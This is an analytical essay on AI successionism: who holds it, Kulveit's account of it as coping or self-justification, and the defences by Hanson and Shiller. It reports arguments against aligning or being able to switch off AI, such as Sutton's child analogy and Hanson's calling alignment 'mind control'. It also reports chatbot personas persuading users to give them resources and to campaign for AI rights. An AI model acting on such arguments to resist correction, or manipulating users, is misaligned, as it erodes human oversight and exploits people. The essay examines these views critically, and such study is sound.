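# AI successionism as motivated reasoning, and its effect on safety priorities

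## What successionism is and what its holders are accused of

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity, either by taking control of the future or by existing in people's place. Some critics object on moral grounds. Others argue that successionists have talked themselves into welcoming an outcome that they expect anyway or that their own work makes more likely, and that this attitude makes the development of AI more dangerous.

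In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should willingly hand the future to it. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The audience included staff of the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence US policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. In his own talk, which drew loud applause, Faggella asked the audience to suppose that consciousness, the capacity for experience and so for moral value, is the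 rarest thing in the universe, and that humanity is only its present carrier. If AI could carry it much further and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would not mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in that sense live on. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so others cannot ask these two men what they meant. People who attend a symposium may also disagree with its organiser, as Carson did. Samuel's account is good evidence that someone inside a leading AI company holds such a view, but it gives little indication of how many of his colleagues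 share it.

### Losing control and ceasing to exist

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the word "successionism" its present use. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) defines a successionist as someone who expects AI to lead to human extinction within the lifetimes of people now living and accepts this, even if they are not pleased about it. Vox uses a more demanding definition, in which successionists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to restrain AI or align it with human values, and would hand over the world to AI even if that meant human extinction.

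A person can meet Critch's test through indifference alone. He lists six attitudes that might lead someone to meet it. Egoists care more about their own goals, or their tribe's, than about humanity. Shortsighted people focus on a near goal and ignore what follows. Misanthropes want humanity punished. Some transhumanists, who want technology to transform the human species, would sacrifice existing humanity for the transformation. Some people may love an AI companion so much that human death for its sake comes to seem beautiful. Others think of AIs as humanity's children and of extinction as an ordinary change of generations. Critch says he has met people of several of these kinds.

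Given this list, the accusation of motivated reasoning applies only to people who think replacing humanity is acceptable from some point of view wider than their own. An egoist who would trade humanity's survival for his own success doesn't need to believe the trade is good for anyone else, so there is no reasoning for his wishes to bias.

"Replacement" is ambiguous too. People might lose control of the future but live on, perhaps very comfortably, while AI systems decide where civilisation goes. Or people might die out, leaving AIs as the only beings for whom things can go well or badly. Someone can accept the loss of control because they expect AI to look after people better than people do, and still regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay written after three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) uses "successionism" only for welcoming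 extinction, which she thinks is uncommon. She uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. Under the broad definition, handoverism is also a form of successionism, because AI replaces people in control.

A public dispute over handing power to AI began in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that executives at other companies were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, which summarises the Axios report, unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should safely hand over authority. Anthropic disputed this. Amodei called the idea of turning government over to AI "terrible"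 in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He also complained that people confuse AI running the world with AI doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, answered that support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at the company have been much more explicit.

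Amodei's distinction is sound whatever one thinks of the disavowal. Williams himself defines handoverism in terms of *ultimate* control over the direction of the species, and a company that lets AI write its software has not given up that control.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the term obscures a larger group of people, who want to replace biological humans with transformed versions of themselves, through radical enhancement or by copying minds into computers. AI successionists, by contrast, would build the replacement from scratch. Torres thinks the result for everyone else would be much the same, because enhanced beings would have little reason to keep a species that uses up resources and contributes nothing. Torres therefore considers peaceful coexistence implausible.

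That is a forecast about what transformed humans would do, and many who hope for the transformation reject it. The difference between the groups matters a lot for the psychological accusation, because someone who expects to become the successor does not have to make peace with being replaced.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about succession slide between four claims:

1. AI will replace humanity.
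2. Some replacement of humanity by AI could be good.
3. The replacement that AI development is now likely to produce would be good.
4. People should hasten it.

Someone can expect AI to replace or rule humanity without approving of it. Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 per cent, and asked his readers to help him lower it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and he saw no alternative for humanity. He added that it was still much better than everyone dying. It is unclear whether this makes him a successionist, since he ranks handover above extinction without calling it good. Yet a listener could easily hear consent in what he said, and the phrase Axios's sources used about Anthropic staff,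 that humans "will and should" hand over authority, combines a forecast with a recommendation.

A person can believe that some replacement for humanity could be good and still dread every AI now in development. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and philosophy, considers conditions that a good successor might have to meet. He asks whether AIs would be conscious, noting that existing systems have nothing like the brain waves that seem closely linked to consciousness in humans. He would be more willing to accept successors that were clearly many distinct individuals, but he is unsure whether a society of AIs would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He also asks which human pursuits would survive. An AI whose only aim was to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics helps with that, but it might have no use for art. Someone who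 reasons like this is a *demanding* successionist, who would welcome only some successors and cares which kind gets built.

To go from accepting some AI successors to accepting the likely one, a person also needs a belief about what AI companies will produce. The researcher at the New York drinks is an *undemanding* successionist, someone with hardly any conditions for accepting a successor. He is content because AIs learn from human text, which is true of practically every existing language model.

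To favor hastening succession, a person must also believe that delay has a downside and that speed will not make the successor worse. According to Vox, Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022, holds that the best thing people can do is develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. But a successionist who requires the successor to be conscious or kind, and who believes nobody yet knows how to make such an AI, has a strong reason to want slower development. So two successionists may disagree about almost every decision an AI company makes.

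### More wellbeing or more intelligence

Successionists mostly defend their view in one of two ways. The first is utilitarian, which means it judges an outcome by the total wellbeing in it, regardless of who has that wellbeing. If happiness counts equally in a brain and in a machine, and the same resources could support far more AIs than people, or far happier ones, then a world of AIs could contain more of what matters than a world of humans. Preferring the human world then looks like favouritism towards one's own species. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of this in 2015, calling him a speciesist.

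In utilitarian terms, *N* beings with average wellbeing *w* contribute *N* × *w* to total value. If AIs feel nothing, *w* is zero, and a galaxy full of them is worth no more than an empty one. If they suffer, *w* is negative and the empty galaxy is better. The utilitarian case therefore depends on whether AIs can have experiences and what those experiences are like. Faggella's talk in New York made a similar case, since he wanted AI to spread consciousness.

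Accelerationist successionists value intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Verdon, quoted by Vox, describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This view doesn't require the systems to feel anything. But it is hard to say exactly what there should be more of. One standard mathematical measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that can reproduce an object exactly. Random noise scores highest on this measure, and nobody wants to fill the universe with noise. An accelerationist can say that he means intelligence, but then he must explain why intelligence is worth having when no one enjoys it or benefits from it.

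Some people take neither route. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award in 2025, told an essayist whose piece is excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that AIs are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the conversation came to AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. His comparison appeals to what parents owe their children rather than to the size of any total.

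People's reasons for supporting successionism affect what they have reason to check before handing control to AI. A consistent utilitarian has to find out whether the AI feels and whether its life goes well, while an accelerationist can be satisfied once it is more capable than people.

### The accusation in three parts

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Alignment alone does not rule out succession, because an AI might faithfully obey a user who does not care whether humanity survives, as Critch points out. *Racing* means spending less effort or time on safety in order to build powerful AI before rivals do.

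The critics also borrow three terms from psychology. *Motivated reasoning* is steering one's reasoning, usually without noticing, towards a conclusion one wants. An engineer does this when he reads every line of an alarming study of his product but only the summary of a reassuring one. *Rationalization* is finding reasons for a belief or an act that one actually adopted for other reasons. The same engineer does this if he took the job for the salary and now explains that he took it to benefit science. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own conduct. The engineer could reduce it by leaving the job, but changing a belief is usually easier.

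The first allegation, the *coping explanation*, is that people who think replacement is inevitable cannot bear to think it bad, and so come to think it good. Its starting point, a feeling of helplessness, is credible. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), quotes Teslo's report of a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among the people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. But people who want to be stopped have plainly not persuaded themselves that all is well, so critics still have to show that helplessness turns into approval.

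According to the *self-justification explanation*, people welcome replacement out of guilt rather than fear, because it excuses their own work on dangerous AI. If the successor deserves to inherit the world, the person who builds it has done nothing wrong. This explanation can apply only to people who build AI, fund it or cheer it on, since a worried bystander has nothing to excuse, whereas the coping explanation can apply to anyone who expects to be replaced.

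Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, combines the two in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that dissonance grows as human-level AI gets nearer and as people become socially closer to those building it, and that it favours stories in which working on AI makes you a hero, you are on the right side of history, and the future will be good. The promise of a good future soothes fear, and being a hero soothes guilt. His argument is about which ideas spread through a culture. A comforting story can prevail because more people repeat it, even if none of them reasoned dishonestly. His version is therefore harder to refute by pointing to one sincere and careful successionist, but also harder to apply to any particular one.

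The remaining allegation is that the attitude harms safety by weakening alignment work, encouraging racing, or making regulation harder to agree on. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of people building AI, fears the effect on regulation. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, she describes a smaller group with "successionist-lite" views, who don't mind whether humans or AIs run things or would even prefer AIs. She doubts that safety policy can advance while prominent voices cannot agree that humans should stay in control. Critch worries that people who tolerate replacement will help steer the economy towards it.

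Each of these allegations could be true while the others are false. A philosopher with no stake in the industry might reach successionism by honest argument and then advise a government to drop its safety rules. An engineer might adopt the view only for comfort, as critics allege, but cause no harm by it because he does the same work he would have done anyway.

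## The case that successionism is coping or self-justification

Jan Kulveit published the most detailed version of the psychological charge, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, in October 2025. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he spends most of the essay on why it would spread rather than whether it is true. Memetics studies how ideas, stories and slogans, called *memes*, become common or disappear as people copy them from one another with small changes.

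Kulveit notes that people pass on ideas that comfort them, but also ideas that improve their lives, ideas that come with an instruction to spread them, and ideas that social media algorithms promote. He explains the appeal of comforting ideas with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. The belief that a certain kind of dark cloud brings rain, for example, is useful because it improves predictions. But a person can also hold two conflicting beliefs, and Kulveit treats the resulting discomfort, cognitive dissonance, as another error the brain tries to reduce. An idea that reconciles the two beliefs then feels like an improvement, whether or not it is true.

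The argument doesn't depend on this theory of the brain. It requires only that people dislike the conflict and tend to adopt and repeat whatever eases it, which psychologists can test by experiment. When many people feel the same conflict, any story that eases it has a large potential audience. People constantly vary and recombine ideas. Most of the results don't spread, but eventually, without anyone needing to plan it, someone finds a version that eases the conflict, and others adopt it.

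### Five tensions and a story that relieves them

Kulveit lists five tensions surrounding AI, the first of which he calls the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument for worrying about it, which is that minds much more powerful than ours would be hard to control and a future they shaped would probably not reflect our values. They work on such minds anyway, which conflicts with the wish almost everyone has to see themselves as the hero of their own story.

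Another tension is sadness at becoming obsolete. Even someone who expects AI to be safe may grieve at the prospect of a world where human choices, skills and discoveries hardly matter. People also dread catastrophe, and because it hurts to think about the end of everything of value, they have a reason to play down the danger or see it differently. They also want to be on the winning side, and if AI's rise looks certain, opposing it looks like joining the losers. Finally, technology has mostly made life better for several centuries, and anyone who has concluded that progress is good will struggle with the thought that the next advance might kill them.

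People may also want to be on the winning side because it pays. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a post by an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon". He claims that being "agi pilled", or convinced that human-level AI is coming, has been the best predictor of success for decades. He adds that an organisation ends up bringing AI about faster, and devoting more of itself to that, whatever its original goal. An employee who warms to AI's rise because his shares have gone up is responding to an incentive, so his reasoning is motivated even though he had no inner conflict to relieve.

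Together, the five tensions favour the kind of story Kulveit describes, with a hero, a right side of history and a good future. Successionism offers all three. Teslo cites as an example Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which proposes that humanity might fulfil its purpose by creating its successors. Davis describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On that view, AI engineers are doing what humanity exists to do, and their work ends in human extinction.

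Successionism is also easier to maintain than more ordinary excuses, though Kulveit does not make this point. A successionist can accept everything that safety researchers say about losing control and still feel fine about it, whereas an engineer who tells himself that AI will stay under control has to defend that belief every time a model misbehaves.

### The older ideas it draws on

People seldom invent an ideology from nothing, and Kulveit sorts the existing ideas that successionism can draw on into four kinds. One kind lowers the value of humanity, so that losing it seems less sad. He quotes a post by Daniel Faggella, the organiser of the Worthy Successor symposium: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". Kulveit also includes some environmentalist guilt here, since a person who feels that humanity has treated animals and the planet terribly may come to think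 it fair for something better to take over.

Other ideas raise the successor's standing. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Many people in Western countries grew up admiring civil rights campaigners, who widened the circle of those whose interests count, and this can easily lead them to treat a preference for humans as another prejudice. Kulveit adds that philosophy can produce plausible arguments for almost any conclusion, and that most people cannot tell the good ones from the bad. One of his examples is an argument by Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, writing as Beff Jezos. Verdon claims that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more energy, and concludes that people should help this process along. Even if the physics is right, it does not follow that people have a duty to help.

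A third group of ideas makes replacement seem inevitable. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, for whom "the only real choice" is whether to speed the technology up themselves or leave that to others. Kulveit observes that basically every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history is going. But he also has the impression that a great many large ideologies of all sorts do too, so the claim is weak evidence that an ideology is dangerous.

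The remaining ideas celebrate strength, and Kulveit quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as an example: "We are not victims, we are conquerors." Andreessen's manifesto borrows from Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism and co-author of the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen is an odd example, because in the same passage he says that humans will always be the masters of technology, a conclusion that a successionist who borrowed his tone would have to reject.

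The quotations show that prominent people in technology use the materials. They are weaker evidence that anyone adopted the materials for comfort, since each writer might simply believe what he wrote.

Kulveit also says that chatbots can repeat these ideas, a means of spreading that earlier ideologies lacked. Where no company moderates chatbots, the characters that last are those that users give time, money or protection, and claiming to be conscious or forming an intimate bond helps them last. AI companies instead push their own assistants to seem harmless and often to deny that they are conscious. Kulveit expects chatbots to spread mostly milder ideas, such as human-AI partnership, and is unsure of the overall effect. If someone comes to favour succession out of affection for a chatbot, neither fear of the future nor guilt about work explains their view.

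### Where fear and guilt come apart

The coping and self-justification explanations concern different people and predict different changes of mind. Kulveit does not separate them, and a single engineer may well feel both fear and guilt.

| | Coping explanation | Self-justification explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be affected | Anyone who expects replacement, including people with no link to the industry | People who build, fund or promote AI |
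| Beliefs in conflict | "This is going to happen" and "this would be terrible" | "I am a good person" and "my work may help to destroy humanity" |
| What should relieve the tension | Seeing replacement as good, or as avoidable | Seeing the work as good, or giving it up |
| If people learn that AI can be stopped | Approval of replacement should fall | Builders lose an excuse, so they may need to approve of replacement even more |

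The last row matters most because believing that dangerous AI is inevitable has opposite effects in the two explanations. If successionism is a response to fear, this belief causes the fear, since nobody has to make peace with a disaster they expect to prevent. If successionism is a response to guilt, the same belief eases the guilt, since an engineer who thinks somebody will build dangerous AI whatever he does can tell himself that his own contribution makes no difference. So if critics persuade the public that AI development can stop, frightened bystanders should find successionism less attractive, while people in the industry might cling to it.

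According to Teslo, Elon Musk first took an interest in AI to fight Larry Page's successionism. Musk now says that superintelligence reaching the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and Teslo thinks he seems to have "made peace" with replacement. This could be coping, since Musk expects AI to surpass humanity, or self-justification, since he runs a company that builds it. The timing slightly favours self-justification. Axios, which *Being Against Handoverism* quotes, reports that Musk has held for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". So for years he expected humanity to lose its place and fought the idea that this was fine. He has since started building AI himself, but AI has also come much closer over the same period, which would increase his fear.

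Musk also likes to provoke people, and one remark about bootloaders is weak evidence of how he feels. Axios notes that he has backed technology to link brains to computers so that humans can keep an advantage. He would have little reason to fund that if he had fully accepted replacement.

### Closeness to AI, and the other ways out

Kulveit predicts that dissonance grows with closeness to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) and to its developers. Others could check this fairly easily by asking people at different distances from the AI companies what they think of AI replacing humans, and asking again as the technology improves. If approval did not rise with closeness, the theory would be in doubt.

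If approval did rise, the reason might be that people who already like the idea of artificial successors are more likely to take jobs building them. Moravec was writing about mind children in the 1980s, when very few people thought AGI was near, so he at least was probably not calming a fear of imminent replacement. Kulveit can answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads now, whoever thought of it first. To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they joined an AI company until some time afterwards.

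Kulveit admits that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. He says popular alternatives include believing that it is better if the good guys develop AGI, that people have to be close to the work to make it safer, and that the risk is not that high. This fits Teslo's impression that few people in San Francisco welcome extinction, though she has overheard some call it acceptable if something better replaced humanity.

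The admission limits what the theory can explain. If several stories would ease an engineer's conscience, his need for ease does not explain why he chose successionism. He may have chosen it because of what he already believed about consciousness or the value of human life, which successionists say is the basis of their view. An engineer who is satisfied with "better us than them" also has less need for a more radical story. The pressure Kulveit describes could therefore be strong and still produce very few successionists.

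An ordinary excuse like "Better that the good guys build it" may settle an engineer's conscience, but it doesn't comfort someone who is sad that human achievement will stop mattering. Successionism offers that person comfort too, because in that view human achievement is the beginning of a longer story.

Kulveit doubts that people become successionists simply because they find the arguments convincing. He says ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that people without some training in philosophy will tend to settle on an ethics that suits what they already believe. He also has the impression, though he offers no count, that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that those who look at the reasons find clear mistakes. His case depends heavily on the arguments for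 successionism being weak, because if they were good, nobody would need dissonance to explain why people accept them.

A better sign of motivated reasoning is a gap between what a person's arguments support and what the person believes. Kulveit describes such a gap in successionists, who he says often defend the modest claim that some succession might be desirable and then rely on the bolder claim that the likely kinds are good. Only the bolder claim would give much comfort to an engineer who works on today's AI, because the system his company is building may be nothing like the desirable successor in the modest claim.

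The charge of coping or self-justification is most plausible against undemanding successionists, such as the researcher at the New York symposium, whose reason for not minding human extinction would apply to any language model he worked on. A demanding successionist gets much less relief from her view, because she still has to worry about losing humanity and also about whether anyone is building the right kind of mind to follow it.

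Kulveit hopes that knowing about this pressure will help protect people from it. He advises readers to pause when they find a surprisingly elegant way to resolve the tension, especially one that makes them the hero. The same advice applies to safety researchers who have concluded that the best way to protect humanity is to take a well-paid job at an AI company.

### The comparison with death

People cope with the inevitability of death in different ways. Some avoid thinking about it. Others decide that fighting it is pointless and get on with their lives. Still others come to see it as good, because it is natural or because life would have no meaning without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who regards death as simply bad, has suggested that if something hit people on the head with a baseball bat every week, they would eventually start saying that it built character. On this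 comparison, successionists cope with the death of humanity by coming to see it as good, as many people do with their own death.

The comparison makes the coping explanation easier to believe, because it shows ordinary people reacting similarly to a different loss. It also helps separate resignation from approval. The AI company employee told Teslo that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and she writes that he said it as casually as someone stating a fact about tides. He had accepted AI rule as many people accept death, without coming to prefer it.

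Accepting death is hardly a distortion, since everyone has excellent grounds for expecting to die, but people have much weaker grounds for certainty that AI will replace humanity. Someone who treats this uncertain disaster as settled and then finds reasons to like it could have used motivated reasoning at either step. He may have exaggerated how inevitable replacement is because giving up is restful, or honestly judged it inevitable and then talked himself into approving.

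Yudkowsky's example of people being hit on the head with a bat is persuasive because we can picture people who aren't being hit, and they plainly don't want to start. We can't make the same comparison for death, because everyone dies. AI replacement is more like the bat, since a successionist can at least imagine a future in which humanity stays in charge and flourishes. If he would prefer that future whenever he believed it possible, his approval of replacement was probably a way of coping, whereas if he would still choose the AIs, his approval is probably sincere.

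### Relief from having to decide

Some critics think handing the world to AI is also comforting because nobody has to take responsibility for it any more. Modern institutions often replace personal judgement with procedure. Hospitals and universities send proposed medical studies to review boards, and governments buy things under slow and strict rules. They had good reasons for this, since individuals left to their own judgement had sometimes done bad things. But procedure also protects the people who follow it from blame. An official whose decision ends in disaster can say he did everything he could if he took the advice of lawyers and accredited experts, but not if he trusted the good character of an old friend.

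An AI that knows better than any expert would offer the most complete protection from blame, because someone who does whatever it recommends has made no choice that others can hold against him. Critics argue that a culture already suspicious of personal judgement will gradually let machines decide and hardly notice when it gave anything up. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a related remark by Teslo that AI inverts Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time the stated goal of technology is to reduce human agency.

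Fear of responsibility differs from self-justification because the person wants the decision never to have been his, whereas a guilty engineer wants to hear that what he did was right. This fear can explain why some successionists would let AI direct a humanity that survives, but not why others welcome extinction, since people can avoid blame without it.

People can also have respectable reasons to want machines to decide. Human leaders have a mixed record at best, and someone might sincerely expect an AI to be less corrupt or less cruel. The suspicion of motivated reasoning becomes stronger when people propose to hand over decisions without asking how anyone would find out whether the AI decides well. Teslo makes this complaint about the optimistic versions of handover, which begin once people are satisfied that the AI is benevolent. She says it is unclear how they could ever establish that.

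### The religious reading

Other critics think successionists are looking for something to hope for or belong to. Samuel discussed this in an episode of Vox's podcast *The Gray Area* about how successionism borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why AI is a dangerous thing to worship. Torres makes a similar charge against the wider community around AI. According to The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Torres argues that people in search of purpose and hope have adopted a worldview "just like Christianity" while believing they are guided by science alone.

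On this reading, a person can become a successionist without feeling fear or guilt. A young programmer who has never worried about AI risk might still want his life to serve something larger than himself, and the growth of intelligence across the universe could give him that purpose. Some critics trace this desire to mathematics and programming. A gifted child finds these subjects cleaner and more orderly than everyday life, earns praise and power by mastering them, and may grow up to believe that whatever is best must be abstract and that human beings are a poor copy of it. Successionism would then be a matter of taste, formed long before the person had any reason to fear AI.

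Successionism does resemble religion in some cases, and Verdon himself calls e/acc a "meta-religion". But an idea can resemble a religious one without anyone holding it for religious reasons. Plans to cure disease, for example, also offer an escape from suffering, but people support them because they expect the cures to work.

Writers on both sides of the AI debate have also faced the same accusation. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes how commentators called the split between those who want to speed AI up and those who want to pause it a "religious schism", with each side supposedly devout without knowing it. Opponents of the climate movement similarly call its scientists fanatics. The Immanent Frame considers Torres's own history relevant. Torres grew up among Evangelical Christians who expected the apocalypse and later joined the New Atheists, a movement of the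 2000s that campaigned against religion in public life. Someone with that past may be unusually quick to recognise an apocalyptic prophecy, or may see one where there is none.

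## How successionists defend the view and answer the charge

Kulveit's explanation assumes that the arguments for successionism are weak. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Derek Shiller made two of the most detailed cases for AI successors before Kulveit published his 2025 essay. Both accuse people who fear replacement of being biased themselves.

### AI as humanity's children

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*, traces the idea that replacement could be desirable to Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and a 1994 article by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Moravec as saying he was less alarmed than many people because he considered future machines "our progeny". Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and run the world differently, and most are glad if their children are cleverer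 than they are. Moravec thought people could feel the same way about machines built in their likeness.

Richard Sutton compares AI to children to argue against controlling it. In a remark that Kulveit quotes, he says that people guide and teach their children, but the children "grow into their own beings", and he expects AI to be no different. He has also said that if people were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, it would be all right for them to go. He also argues that nobody can stop succession, but even if it is inevitable, that would not make it good.

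Parents can let go because children are born with much of what makes people decent, including a capacity for affection, whereas an AI has only what its developers and its training give it. Someone who accepts Sutton's comparison still has to ask whether the AI has turned out well, since few parents would hand their house to a child who might kill them. Kulveit also doubts that AI developers have the right to choose everyone's heirs. Most people want their own children to inherit the future, so he thinks AI could replace humanity mainly by force or trickery.

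Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks AIs are literally people's descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their behaviour and their descendants'. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he thinks most human genes, in this sense, have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers want AIs to share our world, so they build in tendencies to express and value things like love, laughter, art, law and liberty. When AIs help build better AIs, they will tend to pass these on. Hanson concludes that AIs will carry our genes, and that anyone whose instinct is to fight AI is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

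Hanson compares future AIs to people who settle space. Someone might want to forbid people to leave Earth because space is so big that the settlers would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. If both groups already existed, people on Earth might have reason to take Earth's side. But nobody lives in space yet, and the settlers would be as much the descendants of today's people as Earth's future inhabitants would be. Hanson thinks the same is true of future AIs and future humans.

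Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to leave them, and a couple who use contraception have not made a mistake. Hanson's definition of a gene also helps his critics, because an AI that did not come to value love or liberty would carry few of people's cultural genes and would hardly count as their descendant. Hanson therefore has good reason to care whether developers succeed in passing those values on. Yet he rejects the demand that AIs be fully aligned, which he calls eternal enslavement or mind control. He could reply that parents can't guarantee their children's values either, but parents have much more experience of how children turn out than developers have of how AIs do.

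### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) starts from what people owe to future generations. He assumes people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness and friendship. He also assumes designers could fairly easily leave out human failings. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So people grow old and sick, give in to temptation and treat each other cruelly, but AIs need not.

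Most people agree that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit now. Shiller's example is contributing to global warming for economic gain. But if a policy changes when and with whom people have children, those who suffer from it a century later would never have existed without it, so they cannot say it made them worse off. Shiller reasons that if the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a worse future, not because it harms particular individuals. He thinks people therefore have a similar reason to make the future much better when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He calls this the *Future Beneficence Principle*.

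Shiller responds to the objection that harming is worse than failing to help. He argues that this distinction makes little sense when a choice determines who will exist, because the choice doesn't raise or lower any particular person's wellbeing. He adds that most policies with large effects on the distant future do some harm as well as some good. Anyone who counted only the harm would have to oppose policies that are good on the whole.

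Shiller also argues that land, energy and raw materials are limited, and that the resources that keep humans alive could instead support artificial creatures with much better lives. If what one person uses could support ten AIs, each with twice that person's wellbeing, replacing people with AIs would increase total wellbeing twentyfold and double the average, so it would be an improvement by either measure. He concludes that once people can design such creatures, they should engineer their own extinction to make room for them.

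Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would die out over generations, each perhaps much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he allows that humanity might do nothing wrong by refusing to replace itself. He claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

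These concessions make Shiller's proposal unlikely to be carried out. Humanity survives as long as one community keeps having children, and Shiller would not stop them. His principle also applies only if the sacrifice is comparatively small. Kulveit objects that extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled so that later ones could live. People who feel as Kulveit does would lose a great deal by giving up humanity's future, even if they lived their own lives in comfort.

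Shiller considers several reasons to keep humans. One is that hardship and the risk of failure make achievements more valuable. He accepts this but thinks it very unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery, and says designers could give AIs a better set of limitations. He says that if humans make the world more diverse, a small number of them would be enough. He also considers improving humans instead of replacing them, but expects designing good minds from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that were never made to be easy to fix. He adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

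Kulveit is more hopeful about improving humans. He thinks individuals could become much smarter and wiser, and humanity as a whole could improve even more. If an improved humanity chose after reflection to hand over to AI, he would regard that very differently from a handover that competition forced on people. Shiller sets no date and rules out force, so he could agree to wait.

### What a worthy successor would carry on

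Dan Faggella devotes a series of his podcast, The Trajectory, to which minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He wants a successor to have both consciousness and *potentia*, Spinoza's Latin term for a being's power to act, as opposed to its power over others. Kulveit quotes him describing such a being as "above man as man is above rodents".

Critics suspect that any such standard leaves out most of what people value. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* illustrates this with a walker who meets a "forest successionist". He offers her plastic plants that are greener than real ones. She says she likes real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. He replies that advanced technology could provide more of each, and that only backward sentiment makes her refuse. People probably can't list everything that makes a forest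 good, so a machine that maximised what they listed might destroy something they forgot to mention. Love and happiness are even harder to specify.

A commenter on the essay thinks the example is unfair, because a forest of plastic plants would obviously be worse. He asks readers to imagine a better forest, with giant trees that are easy to climb, glowing mushrooms to light the way at night, no ticks or mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. He would gladly replace many of today's forests with it, but would keep some because he values variety. He argues that, like forests, whoever inherits the Earth could be better than what exists now.

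I find both of them persuasive about forests, but people can visit a new forest and change their minds, whereas extinct people could not.

The same commenter imagines a future in which someone knows an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that he prefers it to any child he might have, and lets it carry on in his place. If you expect to feel this way in fifty years, without being tricked or addicted, the commenter asks, why not accept the conclusion now? But it is hard to know that nobody tricked you. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI chatbot, have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He expects later systems to be much more persuasive, whether or not they have better values. So people might come to prefer an AI heir that is no better than a human one.

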